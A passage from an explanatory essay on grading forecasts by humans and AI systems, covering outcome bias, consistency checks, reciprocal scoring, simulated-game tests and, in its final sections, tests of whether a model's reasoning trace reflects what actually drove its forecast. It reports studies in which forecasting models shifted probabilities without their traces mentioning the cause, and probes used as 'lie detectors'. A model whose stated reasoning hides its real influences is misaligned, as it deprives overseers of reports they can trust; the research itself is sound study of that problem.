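If the bad events are spread evenly and independently, the chance that all five key events for a question are sound is 0.683⁵, or about 15%. Key events may be more reliable than the rest, since they usually get the most coverage. However, the reviewers didn't check every causal link or impact rating, and the impact ratings decide which events count as key.

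Chi and colleagues also compared the graphs with Polymarket prices. A graph's overall direction matched the overall price movement on 75.3% of 81 questions. This isn't very strong evidence, because prices usually move towards the outcome by the end and the agent that built the graph already knew the outcome. Agreement was 59.7% on a harder test, which checked whether the price moved in the direction the graph implied around the date of each event.

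### When a sound forecast looks wrong

Suppose that 20% was the right probability for the fall of the coalition. If the government had survived, the key events might have been the quarrel, the deal, the polls, a party conference that backed the coalition, and the budget vote. The agent had three of these. (It also had the vote, but parliament held it on 10 December, too late to match the agent's date.)

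| | The government survives (80%) | The government falls (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| **Brier score** | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| **Key-event recall** | 60% | 20% |

The agent's graph is the same in both columns, but its recall falls by two thirds because somebody leaked a recording four weeks after the forecast. No article from October could have revealed that leak. Key-event recall is therefore partly a second outcome score, and a sound forecast that gives an event a low probability will do badly on both recall and the outcome score if the event happens.

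It also has a weakness as an outcome score that the Brier score doesn't. The graph doesn't include a probability for each path, so an agent that gives the government a 20% chance of falling and one that gives it a 45% chance would both expect a higher score from describing its survival than its fall. They could expect an even higher score from listing the events of both stories, because recall doesn't penalize extra events.

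This also makes the results for correct forecasts harder to interpret. An agent that expects the right outcome will tend to write about events that lead to it, and those are the events in the reference. Correct forecasts could then have higher recall even if their reasoning was no better.

Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues face the same difficulty in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*. For each question that an AI agent repeatedly got wrong, they can't tell whether the question was beyond the agent's ability or simply had a surprising outcome.

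### Outcome bias

People judge decisions by their results even when they have all the information the decision maker had. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate the thinking behind medical decisions, from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician went ahead with a bypass operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from the operation. The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all the matched cases, success raised the average rating by 0.70.

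Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people. Many of the students had copied an earlier answer, but here each person saw only one outcome, so nobody could do this. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. The 44 people who said outcomes shouldn't count also gave higher ratings after a success (1.71) than after a failure (0.96). Most of the others thought outcomes should count, so they may have been applying a principle rather than making a mistake. FORRT's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists no other attempt to repeat the experiment.

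Hindsight bias is a related problem that distorts how likely an outcome seems to have been, whereas outcome bias can affect a grade even when everyone knows the odds. In the experiments in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 1975), people who learned how a historical episode had ended gave that ending a higher probability. They also changed their minds about which facts were relevant, largely without realizing it. This matters for source precision because an agent judging which October articles were relevant already knows that the government fell.

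Baron and Hershey suggest that an outcome draws attention to the arguments that pointed toward it. For example, a death on the operating table draws attention to the risks of surgery. WorldReasoner's graphs can include events that made the outcome less likely, which should help counter this effect. But the agent still has access to the outcome when it chooses and weighs those events.

Graders can sometimes fairly take the outcome into account. Baron and Hershey accept that it can be evidence about what a decision maker knew, if the grader doesn't already know this. Someone who gives a two-sentence rationale for a forecast of 2% may have had good reasons that she left out, and being right makes this a little more likely. The grader has less to infer about an AI agent whose searches and sources are on record, although the record doesn't show what the model remembers from training.

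Language models may have similar biases when they act as graders. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) cites a study in which knowing the outcome shifted models' judgments about clinical timelines. In Jhang's own test, the model learns one of two possible outcomes and then has to estimate its probability from the situation alone. A benchmark could adapt this by having its judge grade the same rationale twice, once with each outcome. The difference between the grades would show how much the judge relies on hindsight.

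### Checks that stop at the forecast date

The best argument for source precision is that it requires no foresight. The agent can cite only articles published before the simulated date, so it is not penalised for failing to predict the leaked recording. This is an advantage over key-event recall, but the choice of reference articles still depends on the outcome. The score also counts only citations that match a reference article exactly, so an agent that read another newspaper's report of the budget deal may get no credit for it.

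Graders could remove more of the hindsight by counting only key events from before the forecast date. They could also have someone choose the important articles before the question resolves. Some checks don't need a reference, such as whether a source existed on the forecast date and whether it supports the claim.

Another option is to rate the evidence directly. In Prophet Arena, a judge model rates reasoning from 1 to 5 on its sources, its use of evidence and three other qualities. Yang and colleagues compared its ratings with those of people who didn't know which model had written the reasoning. Over 170 events, the two sets of ratings differed by 0.42 points on average, which the researchers call striking agreement. But the leading models had similar average ratings, from 3.73 to 3.88. If most ratings are close to 4, the judge's ratings could differ from people's by less than half a point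 and still rank the reasoning differently.

None of these checks can establish whether the cited evidence moved the forecast.

### Reference explanations for time series

*TFRBench*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, applies a similar idea to series such as electricity demand and share prices. To make a reference explanation, one agent looks up events during the forecast period, such as holidays and earnings reports, and a second writes an explanation of how the series will move. A third turns the explanation into numbers without seeing the actual values. If those numbers are no more accurate than a forecast that repeats the last cycle of the series, the explanation goes back for revision, up to three rounds in all. *TFRBench* keeps only explanations whose numbers beat that baseline.

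They defend the use of later events by arguing that anyone who left a holiday out of an explanation would mistake its effect for noise. That makes sense for a holiday, which is known in advance, but less sense for an earnings surprise. The filter also works poorly for share prices, because it requires a reference explanation to come with a forecast that beats the baseline, when the soundest reasoning may be that next week's price is close to unpredictable.

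The judge then rates a model's reasoning from 1 to 5 on four scales. For "forecasting correctness", a 5 means the reasoning perfectly captures the trend, the seasonal pattern and the turning points, so this scale is close to a verbal version of an outcome score. The developers found that models with higher reasoning scores made smaller errors, but a scale like this would produce some of that relationship by itself. *TSRBench*, another 2026 benchmark for time series, reports by contrast that strong reasoning does not guarantee accurate forecasts when context matters.

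The developers also gave models the reference explanations, and the share of forecasts that beat the baseline rose from about 40% to 57%. An improvement was expected because other agents had written those explanations with knowledge of later events, and the developers had selected them for accuracy.

Comparing a model's forecasts with and without reasoning is more informative and requires no reference. Asking Gemini 3 Pro to reason before forecasting cut its error on solar power from 1.037 to 0.834, where 1 is the baseline's typical error, but raised its error on Amazon's share price from 0.715 to 1.114. The developers call this "narrative bias", where a model invents a causal story and then follows it. The judge's scale for subject knowledge doesn't protect against this. On Apple's share price, Gemini 3 Pro with search averaged 5.0 for subject knowledge but 3.3 for correctness.

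### Reading forecasts for mistakes

Scores like these don't show where the reasoning went wrong, so some researchers read the forecasts. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) gave four models 150 questions, with and without up to ten news snippets, and looked for cases where the news turned a right answer into a wrong one. They describe three kinds of mistake.

*Definition drift* means that the model's interpretation of what a question refers to changes. One question was whether applications to MATS, an academic programme, would open in March. The news snippets were mostly about the Mid-America Trucking Show, and the model answered a question about the trucking show instead.

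*Rumour overweighting* means the model treats speculation as fact. One model forecasting whether US tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June switched from No to Yes after reading headlines that such a rise was likely.

*Recency bias* means giving the latest news more weight than the longer pattern. For example, after reading about record highs, a model changed its answer from No to Yes on whether the S&P 500 would be above 6,050 on 13 June.

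The trucking reasoning was wrong regardless of the outcome. The text also shows that the tariff headlines described a possibility rather than a policy. The S&P case is much less clear. The model's stated confidence went from 0.34 for No to 0.54 for Yes. If both numbers are probabilities of Yes, the model made a moderate update on a question that was close to a coin flip. If the index had closed above 6,050, the same reasoning would have looked like a sensible response to the news.

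The confidence figures are unreliable. GPT-4.1 answered 88% of the geopolitical questions correctly without news, but its Brier score was 0.40. A forecaster that gives the correct answer at least a 50% chance that often can't score worse than 0.88 × 0.25 + 0.12 × 1 = 0.34, so some of the figures probably refer to the chosen answer instead of to Yes. Accuracy is safer to use. Averaged over all models and categories, it was 63.7% without news and 62.2% with it, whereas search helped WorldReasoner's agents a good deal. The difference may be that these models got ten snippets from a single query, while an agent can search again if the first results are irrelevant.

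Liptay and colleagues had expert forecasters read 130 forecasts by an agent running Claude Opus 4.6. Half were its worst by Brier score, and half were those where it did worst compared with a stronger AI forecaster the researchers had built. The experts found significant reasoning errors in only 24. Most of the forecasts therefore seemed well reasoned despite their poor scores, and a grader who relied on outcomes would have marked many of them down unfairly.

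One of the 24 concerned a Nigerian lecturers' union that was in the middle of a two-week warning strike in October 2025. The question was whether it would call a new strike of at least a week by the end of the year. The agent said 72%, relying on the union president's warning that the next stage "will be total and there will be no going back". The president had also said that the union would meet first to decide, which the agent noted during its research but left out of its final rationale. The stronger forecaster said 30%, citing progress in the talks and the union's habit of giving the government time. The union suspended the warning strike and signed an agreement in December.

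The other case that Liptay and colleagues describe in detail is a long-delayed environmental bill in Brazil. The agent gave it a 30% chance of passing the lower house by the end of the year. It ran 17 searches, mostly about procedure, and never considered that Brazil was about to host the COP30 climate summit, which gave the government a reason to hurry. The house passed the bill 12 days before the summit. But missing the summit may not fully explain the low forecast, because a second run found the news about COP30 and still gave only 35%.

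The stronger forecaster made its forecasts without knowing the outcomes, so its rationales show what a forecaster could have worked out at the time. This reduces hindsight bias but doesn't remove it, because the researchers still used outcomes to choose which forecasts to read. On the Nigerian question, the 30% forecast scored better than the 72% forecast only because there was no strike. The dropped caveat is better evidence of a mistake than the outcome is, since a reader could have noticed the omission in October by comparing the agent's notes with its rationale.

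Liptay and colleagues acknowledge that reviewing only the forecasts that scored badly misses those that were right for the wrong reason. A random sample, read by people who don't know the outcomes, would include some of these forecasts. Reviewers would have to read more to find each mistake, though, since most of the sample would probably be sound.

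## Checking forecasts against each other and against other forecasters

A grader can check whether a forecaster's answers to related questions are consistent with each other, or how close her answer is to those of other skilled forecasters, without knowing the outcome or reading her rationale. Both checks are possible as soon as the forecasts are in, so they suit questions whose outcomes will be known too late or never.

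### Betting against an inconsistent forecaster

Suppose a forecaster says there is a 70% chance of a ceasefire by June and, when asked separately, a 40% chance of no ceasefire by June. If she believes these numbers, she should be willing to pay $0.70 for a ticket that pays $1 if there is a ceasefire, and $0.40 for a ticket that pays $1 if there isn't. A bettor can sell her both for $1.10. Exactly one ticket will pay, so the bettor keeps $0.10 whatever happens. Philosophers call a set of bets like this a Dutch book.

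Conditional forecasts can be inconsistent in a similar way. Suppose she gives 60% to a ceasefire, and 50% to elections by December if there is one. She should then give 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% to a ceasefire followed by elections. If she says 40%, a bettor can again make a sure gain with three bets at her prices:

| | Ceasefire and elections | Ceasefire, no elections | No ceasefire |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sell her a ticket on both for 0.40** | −0.60 | +0.40 | +0.40 |
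| **Buy half a ticket on a ceasefire for 0.30** | +0.20 | +0.20 | −0.30 |
| **Bet 0.50 on elections, with a refund if there is no ceasefire** | +0.50 | −0.50 | 0 |
| **Total** | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.10 |

The bettor doesn't need to know anything about the war. For the same reason, the check can't identify which of her numbers is wrong.

The size of the sure gain is a crude measure of inconsistency. A forecaster who gives 50% to an event and 60% to its negation is ten points out, and so is one who gives 89% and 1%. But the second forecaster has implied that the chance of the event not happening is both 11% and 1%, which is a much bigger disagreement. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, therefore use log scores. They look for consistent probabilities that would beat the forecaster's total log score in every possible outcome, and measure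 the largest improvement they can guarantee. For an event at p and its negation at q, this comes to

violation = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

For 70% and 40%, the violation is 0.011, meaning that replacing them with 65.2% and 34.8% would improve the total log score by that much whether or not the ceasefire happens. The violation is 0.010 for 50% and 60%, and 0.057 for 89% and 1%. The researchers count a violation of 0.01 or more as a failure. Some tolerance is sensible, because a model whose forecast changes from 48% to 50% between runs can still be useful.

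### Whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

Paleka and colleagues applied ten checks of this kind to language models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They put each question to the model separately and compared its average violation with its Brier score on questions that had resolved. Some questions came from forecasting platforms, and a language model wrote the others from news articles. In the table, a positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters were also less accurate.

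| | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| **Conditional check (the 30% example)** | .92 | .71 |
| **Negation check (the 70% and 40% example)** | .60 | −.36 |
| **Same question in different words** | .57 | .13 |
| **All ten checks** | .62 | .49 |

The conditional check may do best because it is harder to pass without thinking. Someone who answers 50% to everything passes the negation check and gives the same answer to a reworded question, but fails the conditional check, because a 50% chance of A and a 50% chance of B given A imply a 25% chance of both, not 50%.

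These correlations are calculated across forecasters, using a small set of models, and stronger models tend to do better at everything. Error rates on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam without forecasting questions, correlated with the Brier scores at .55 on the platform questions and .38 on the news questions, not far below the figures for all ten checks. Consistency checks may therefore mostly show which model is stronger, which doesn't much help someone decide whether to trust one forecast from a model they already use.

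A forecaster can also be perfectly consistent while knowing nothing about the events. If she treats each event as a separate coin flip and does the arithmetic correctly, she will say 50% for each of two events, 25% for both and 75% for at least one. No bettor can exploit those numbers without knowing something about the events.

The checks are most attractive for distant questions. Paleka and colleagues have also released 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028, and a developer can run them on a new model today. We can still only guess how well the checks indicate accuracy at that range, because their correlations with accuracy come from questions that resolved within months.

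### Making forecasts consistent

Current models still give inconsistent forecasts. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, gave GPT-5.1 a search tool and 1,587 questions from ForecastBench, along with related questions written by another model. The probabilities of a question and its negation should add up to 100%, but the average squared error was 0.047, the same as if they always added up to about 122% or 78%.

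Much of this seems to be noise. Averaging ten runs of each question cut the error on negations by 76%. It cut the error by only 21% on sets of three or more outcomes where exactly one must happen, so that error is probably more systematic.

By contrast, Yang and colleagues found that most models in Prophet Arena did very well on two consistency measures. Those measures compare a model's probabilities for the possible outcomes of one event, and a model can presumably make these add up more easily when it sees them all together. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) sets out a test that compares asking related questions in one chat with asking them in separate chats. Using separate chats is the better way to test whether a model has a stable view.

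Paleka and colleagues made GPT-4o-mini's forecasts more consistent by adjusting them to remove the sure gain, but found no reliable improvement in accuracy. Their measure is a guaranteed improvement in score, but the guarantee covers the whole set of related questions, and they scored only one question from each set.

Making forecasts consistent can reduce their total error while making one of them less accurate. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. These forecasts are inconsistent because every win by at least five points is also a win by at least one. The nearest consistent answer is 45% for both. If the true chances are 40% and 30%, this change reduces the total squared distance from the truth from 0.04 to 0.025, but the first forecast, which was exactly right, is now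 five percentage points too high.

Deciding which probability to change requires knowing why the model gave each one. Yuan and colleagues therefore trained a small language model to read the forecasts and rationales for a set of related questions and revise the probabilities. Training rewarded accuracy and consistency, and discouraged large changes. The table compares this reviser with simpler methods and with versions that each lack one component. Negative numbers are improvements on the original forecasts. Inconsistency here covers negations and larger sets of outcomes.

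| | Brier score | Inconsistency |
|---|---|---|
| **Nearest consistent numbers** | −2.8% | −100% |
| **GPT-5.1 told to make the numbers consistent** | +4.0% | −100% |
| **Average of ten runs** | −6.6% | −42% |
| **Trained reviser** | −9.3% | −86% |
| **Reviser without rationales** | −2.7% | −82% |
| **Reviser without a reward for consistency** | −9.7% | −52% |
| **Reviser with ten runs of one question, no related questions** | −8.9% | −58% |

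Removing the rationales eliminated most of the gain in accuracy. Removing the reward for consistency, or the related questions, didn't significantly change the gain. So the reviser probably became more accurate by learning how to use the rationales, with consistency as a separate benefit. Consistency still matters, because a client can't plan around two forecasts that contradict each other. But a consistency grade seems better suited to finding forecasts that need another look than to ranking forecasters.

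### Paying forecasters to predict one another

Consistency checks compare a forecaster's forecasts only with each other. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes comparing them with the forecasts of other people who have good track records. The organiser divides skilled forecasters into two groups that can't communicate with each other, and pays each person according to how close her forecast is to the other group's median.

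The idea is that if the other group is skilled and works hard, the best way to predict its answer is to work out the right answer. The researchers give the example of Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could all say zero without doing any work, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all build a serious model and say 500 million. In each case, none of them would gain by changing their answer alone, so the prize by itself doesn't favour the serious answer. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the work, and that anyone who does it will reach 500 million, they have to do it too if they want to win.

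The second condition is hard to meet. If a forecaster believes 30% but expects the other group's median to be 20%, she expects to score best by reporting 20%. Reciprocal scoring is therefore not a proper scoring rule for her own belief. She also has a reason to ignore evidence that the others won't find. Karger and colleagues answer that if each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding it, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But a person who finds it must also convince her teammates in order to move the median.

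In the main test of the method, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities for the end of June 2021, such as the oil price and the temperature in New York. The researchers randomly assigned them to compete for accuracy prizes, to compete for prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), or to enter a prize draw that ignored their forecasts. On the main measure, where lower is better, the median was −0.53 with accuracy prizes and −0.52 with reciprocal scoring, which are practically equal (p = 0.40), and −0.34 with the draw. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, the figures were −0.61, −0.51 and −0.32, so reciprocal scoring achieved only about two thirds of the improvement over the draw that accuracy prizes did.

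That is a good result for a method that never uses the outcome. But all ten quantities had recent data that anyone could look up, which gave the participants and the panel an obvious common starting point. An organiser would need reciprocal scoring for forecasts about the next century, which have no such starting point.

### When skilled forecasters share an error

In August 2020, Karger and colleagues asked two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters to estimate US deaths from COVID-19, first with no new policy and then under each of 13 policies. The teams ranked the policies' effects on deaths in 2020 similarly, with a correlation of .83. Their pooled median for deaths in 2020 without a new policy was about 280,000, and the actual figure was nearly 379,000. A forecaster who had said 379,000 would have lost money for being 99,000 above the median.

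The teams' ranges did allow for a toll that high, and an error in the total doesn't show that the ranking of policies was wrong. The teams agreed on that ranking, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because both could read the same epidemiology and were competing to agree. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 7 of 19 forecasters said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, by about 15% on average.

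The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 used reciprocal scoring for its long-run questions, because no one could be paid for correctly predicting human extinction. *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, says participants could also earn money for persuasive arguments and for predicting intermediate steps, such as a small pandemic. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 6% chance of extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster 1%. Reciprocal scoring can't settle that disagreement, because participants should move towards 1% if they have to predict superforecasters and towards 6% if they have to predict experts.

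Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions have now resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. Suppose a superforecaster had said 8.6% while the others' median was 2.3%. Her Brier score would have improved from 0.955 to 0.835, but reciprocal scoring would have penalised her for being further from the group. Reciprocal scoring probably didn't cause the superforecasters' error, because the tournament could grade these questions by outcomes, but it couldn't have detected the error.

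The institute also found no significant correlation between accuracy on the resolved questions and views on long-run risk. A good record on short-term questions therefore gives little guidance about whose median to use as the target.

For AI forecasters, agreement is even weaker evidence. Two copies of one model share training data and most of their mistakes, and different models may all have been exposed to the same human forecasts. Paleka and colleagues warn in their paper on pitfalls that such forecasts can reach a model through its training data as well as search. A system could then match a human panel by repeating forecasts that similar people had already made.

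### Replaying a game to test causal forecasts

Reciprocal scoring lets an organiser ask a causal question directly. Karger and colleagues told forecasters to assume that each policy started immediately and everything else stayed the same, so that nobody would treat a mask mandate as a sign that deaths were already rising.

AI companies are trying other ways around the problem. FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* restricts causal forecasts to cases where one person decides, the system has the full context, and the decision comes soon and is hard to reverse. These conditions presumably make the decision less likely to be a sign of something else. Alexander describes a more general approach, in which the forecaster forecasts every combination of the variables that might matter and then compares cases that differ only in the decision. Ten yes-or-no variables give 1,024 combinations,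 which is far too many for people but feasible for an AI system. At least one company does something similar, but Alexander knows of no studies of how well it works.

In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) describe how the Forecasting Research Institute's Freeciv games can test causal forecasts. A forecaster receives a report on a game at turn 60, with tables of each civilisation's cities, treasury and technologies, and answers questions about turns 90 to 270. The researchers score a causal forecast against what happens in an altered copy of the game.

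They have tried two changes, switching a civilisation's government to a republic and adding 500 gold to its treasury. All nine models in the main comparison made better forecasts for the changed game, on average, when told about the change.

A separate test with Claude Opus 4.5 was less encouraging. Its Brier score was 0.169 at baseline and 0.165 when the question included a condition that changed nothing, so the conditional wording alone didn't make its forecasts worse. When the condition was a switch to a republic, its score was 0.360, worse than answering 50% every time. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model was responding to the content of the change. Its forecasts of the republic's effects may have been badly wrong, or the changed game may have been much harder to predict.

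The games don't yet test ordinary conditional forecasts, which would require a large collection of games in which some civilisations become republics on their own. Researchers could then check whether a model separates the effects of becoming a republic from the traits of civilisations that tend to become one. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute expects to have a better measure of conditional forecasting within a few months.

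Lee and colleagues also suggest playing the same position many times and scoring forecasts against how often the event happens. This would remove most of the luck from outcome scores. In the earlier example, it took about 660 questions to tell a forecaster who correctly says 70% from one who says 80%. In a thousand replays of a single position, the event's frequency would usually fall within three percentage points of 70%, which is close enough to tell the two forecasters apart on that question.

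Skill at forecasting Freeciv may not carry over to politics. Across 30 models, rankings on the game correlated at .43 with rankings on ForecastBench's questions from real-world datasets, and at .63 when the game forecasts looked only 30 turns ahead. Those figures are for ordinary forecasts, so they don't show that a model good at causal questions in the game would be good at them elsewhere. The game's rules are fixed and its computer players follow set routines, while a real government's opponents can change their plans in response to what it does.

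## Testing whether the stated reasoning produced the forecast

A rationale can be sound, well sourced and consistent with the forecaster's other answers without having affected the probability. To test whether it did, researchers have to change the stated reasons, or the evidence behind them, and see whether the probability changes. This is hard with a person, who will remember the first attempt, but researchers can rerun an AI system as often as they like.

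### Why people can be wrong about their own reasons

The classic evidence on people comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). In one experiment, also described in *The limits of introspection*, people who had memorized words such as "ocean" and "moon" were more likely to name Tide as their favourite detergent. When asked why, they tended to talk about the detergent rather than the words.

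Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain a judgment by reporting whatever seems a plausible cause, because they don't observe the mental process behind it. Their reports will be right if the real cause is both noticeable and plausible, and otherwise wrong. In the Korean forecast, the approaching deadline is an obvious reason to give. A forecaster who had just seen that everyone else was at 2% might be less likely to mention that, even if it influenced the forecast more.

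People can also fail to notice that they have changed their minds. Nisbett and Wilson describe a 1970 experiment in which people wrote essays against their own views. Those who believed they had freely chosen to write them moved towards the essay's position, but said they had already held that view a week earlier. A forecaster with this kind of memory would write a misleading post-mortem, so it helps to keep dated records of forecasts.

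Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, call the legacy of this account "mixed". They study choice blindness, in which an experimenter secretly swaps the option a person chose for another one, and the person often explains a choice she never made. These explanations can be fluent, but they don't show that all explanations are invented. A forecaster who works out a base rate on paper has a record of at least that step.

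### Four tests

Suppose an AI system gives the coalition government from the earlier example a 20% chance of falling by the end of the year. According to its reasoning trace, a deal has ended the budget dispute, and bad polls make the parties reluctant to face an election. The table shows four ways to test whether this reasoning is faithful. The probabilities in it are invented.

| Test | What the grader does | A faithful system | A warning sign |
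|---|---|---|---|
| **Remove evidence** | Deletes the article about the deal | Goes to 35%, and its trace no longer relies on the deal | Goes to 35% with practically the same trace |
| **Insert false evidence** | Adds a false report that a minister will resign | Goes to 45% and cites the report, or stays at 20% and explains why it doubts it | Goes to 45% without mentioning the report |
| **Edit the reasoning** | Changes the trace to say that the deal has collapsed, and lets the system finish | Goes to 50% | Stays at 20% |
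| **Read the internal state** | Estimates the system's forecast from its internal calculations while it reasons | The estimate moves as the trace works through the reasons | The estimate is 20% before the trace begins, and stays there |

These results can be misleading. If two articles report the deal, deleting one may not change the forecast even though the deal matters, so the grader has to delete both. A system may correct an edited trace that contradicts the news. Many systems also give a slightly different probability each time they run, so the grader needs several runs with and without the change to distinguish its effect from random variation.

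### Removing and inserting news articles

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) applied several of these tests to models built for forecasting. The researchers work for Eternis, which makes the models, and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI systems. Goodfire's AI research system ran the experiments with human feedback.

The main model was Eternis-Forecaster 8B, which is small by current standards. It answers open questions, such as which court will hold the first hearing for a rapper charged with a terror offence. The prompt usually includes five news articles. The model writes a reasoning trace, then a short answer and the probability that the answer is right.

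For the removal test, the researchers took 354 questions and deleted the articles one at a time, which gave 1,303 pairs of a question and a deleted article. They ran each prompt three times and averaged the probabilities. To see whether the reasoning had changed, they measured how similar the traces were in their words and sequences of characters. Traces differ even between runs of the same prompt, so the researchers counted a change only when deleting an article made the traces less similar than those repeated runs were to each other.

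In 460 pairs, deleting the article moved the probability by more than five percentage points. In 107 of those, or 23%, the trace changed no more than it usually varies. Across all the pairs, changes in the probability and changes in the trace had a rank correlation of only .22.

The 23% is a rough figure because word overlap is a poor measure of whether two traces share the same reasoning. "The deal will hold" and "the deal will not hold" share nearly all their words, so traces with opposite arguments could seem the same. Traces with the same argument could also use quite different words.

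Chance may also account for some of the 460 shifts. Suppose the stated probability varies between runs of the same prompt with a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points. The difference between two averages of three runs then has a standard deviation of

6.5 × √(2/3) ≈ 5.3 percentage points.

About 35% of pairs would pass the five-point threshold even if none of the articles mattered, the same share that passed in the experiment. The real variation may well be smaller. But when a shift is only noise, there is no reason for the trace to change, so noise would add false cases of hidden influence. More runs per prompt would help determine how many of the shifts are noise.

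For the insertion test, Claude Sonnet wrote one misleading article for each of 489 questions and also judged whether the forecasting model's traces cited the article.

| | Trace mentions the false article | Trace does not mention it |
|---|---|---|
| **Forecast follows the article** | 81.2% | 2.5% |
| **Forecast resists the article** | 14.7% | 1.6% |

The article easily misled the model, but the model's reasoning usually mentioned it. The model would therefore score high on faithfulness in this test and very low on evidence. The table slightly overstates how often the model mentioned the article, because it counts a question if any of its three traces did. Among single runs that followed the article, 3.8% didn't mention it.

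Sarfati and colleagues warn that the rates at which the model hides the influence of real and false articles aren't directly comparable, because they have different denominators. The methods also differ, as a judge looked for citations in one test and a formula compared wording in the other. The model may still hide the influence of real articles more often, since a false article written to push a particular answer is hard to overlook and an obvious thing to cite. Nisbett and Wilson found people's reports most accurate under similar conditions.

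### Reading the model's internal state

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. Training the probe doesn't change the model. In the simplest version, the probe averages the activations across the text, multiplies each average by a weight, adds the results, and converts the sum into a probability. Sarfati and colleagues trained their probes on questions with known answers, to predict whether the model's answer was right.

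The best probe for Eternis-Forecaster 8B was better calibrated than the model's stated probabilities, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 4.4 percentage points rather than 9.3. For example, answers with a stated probability of about 93% were right only 70% of the time. But the probe was no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. With either measure, a randomly chosen right answer would have higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 76% of the time.

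A simple correction to the stated probabilities, based on past outcomes, may work as well as the probe. In a separate experiment on mathematics problems, with a model already trained to be well calibrated, the corrected probabilities had a slightly smaller calibration error than the probe's estimates.

The results for GLM-4.5-Air, a general-purpose model, support probes more strongly. The probe gave the right answer more confidence 78% of the time, compared with 69% for the stated probability. Rescaling the stated probabilities couldn't produce that gain, because it would leave their order unchanged. The model's activations therefore contained information about its accuracy that its stated probability didn't reflect.

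The researchers also used a probe on Eternis-Forecaster 8B as what they call a "lie detector". They measured how much the probe's estimate changed when they removed or inserted an article. Across 1,792 cases, these changes had a rank correlation of .57 with changes in the model's stated probability, and the two moved in the same direction 84% of the time. In the 107 removal cases where the trace hadn't changed, they moved in the same direction 78.5% of the time.

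"Lie detector" seems too strong a name for the probe. A shift in the probe's reading doesn't show that the model was concealing anything, or which article the model relied on. A grader has to run the model with and without the article to see the shift, and the stated probabilities from those two runs already show that the forecast has changed. The .57 also can't be fairly compared with the .22 for the traces, because it includes the insertion test, where the false articles usually had an effect. If the probe reads activations from the same runs that produced the stated probabilities, a run that happens to come out more confident could shift both the probe's reading and the stated probability.

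### Asking for the answer before the reasoning

Forced answering is a simpler way to test how much the reasoning matters. Sarfati and colleagues gave a larger model, Eternis-Forecaster 32B, an empty reasoning section, so it had to answer immediately. On 67% of questions in the main test set, its answer matched the one it most often gave after reasoning. On two sets of questions from another source, the answers matched 64% and 56% of the time.

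The model's confidence was also nearly the same with and without reasoning, with a rank correlation of .90 across questions in the main set. Reasoning raised accuracy on that set by only 1.9 percentage points. When the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it 4% of the time and reached the same wrong answer 72% of the time.

A grade for these traces would therefore reveal little about how the model chose most of its answers. But getting the same answer both ways doesn't prove that the reasoning had no role. A person who guesses 20% and then calculates 20% may have been ready to change her mind if the calculation had come out differently. The tests also put the articles in the prompt, so the model had its evidence from the start. An agent that chooses its searches as it goes can't settle on a forecast from evidence it hasn't yet found, and its early reasoning could affect the forecast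 by determining what it reads.

### Editing the reasoning behind a forecast

*TimeOmni-o1*, whose rubric judge an earlier section discussed, reports a test that edits text to see whether the forecast changes to match. In its system, a language model reads a numerical series and news about it, writes a reasoning trace, and ends with an instruction about how the series should move. A separate forecasting model receives a compressed version of the language model's internal state and produces the numerical forecast.

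For each test case, the researchers replaced the instruction's sentence about the size of the peak with each of five versions, ranging from a small fraction of the usual high to well above it, and kept the rest of the text fixed. The rank correlation between the stated and forecast peaks averaged .74, where chance would give zero. For comparison, swapping two separate pairs of neighbours in an otherwise correct order gives .8. In 97.0% of cases, stating the highest peak produced a higher forecast peak than stating the lowest, compared with 50% by chance.

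That is good evidence that the forecasting model uses the instruction. It is weaker evidence that the system's own reasoning is faithful, because the researchers edited text that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had written after seeing the future values. The test changed only the instruction, so it can't show whether the preceding reasoning determined its content. A rank correlation also can't show whether the forecasts moved by the right amount.

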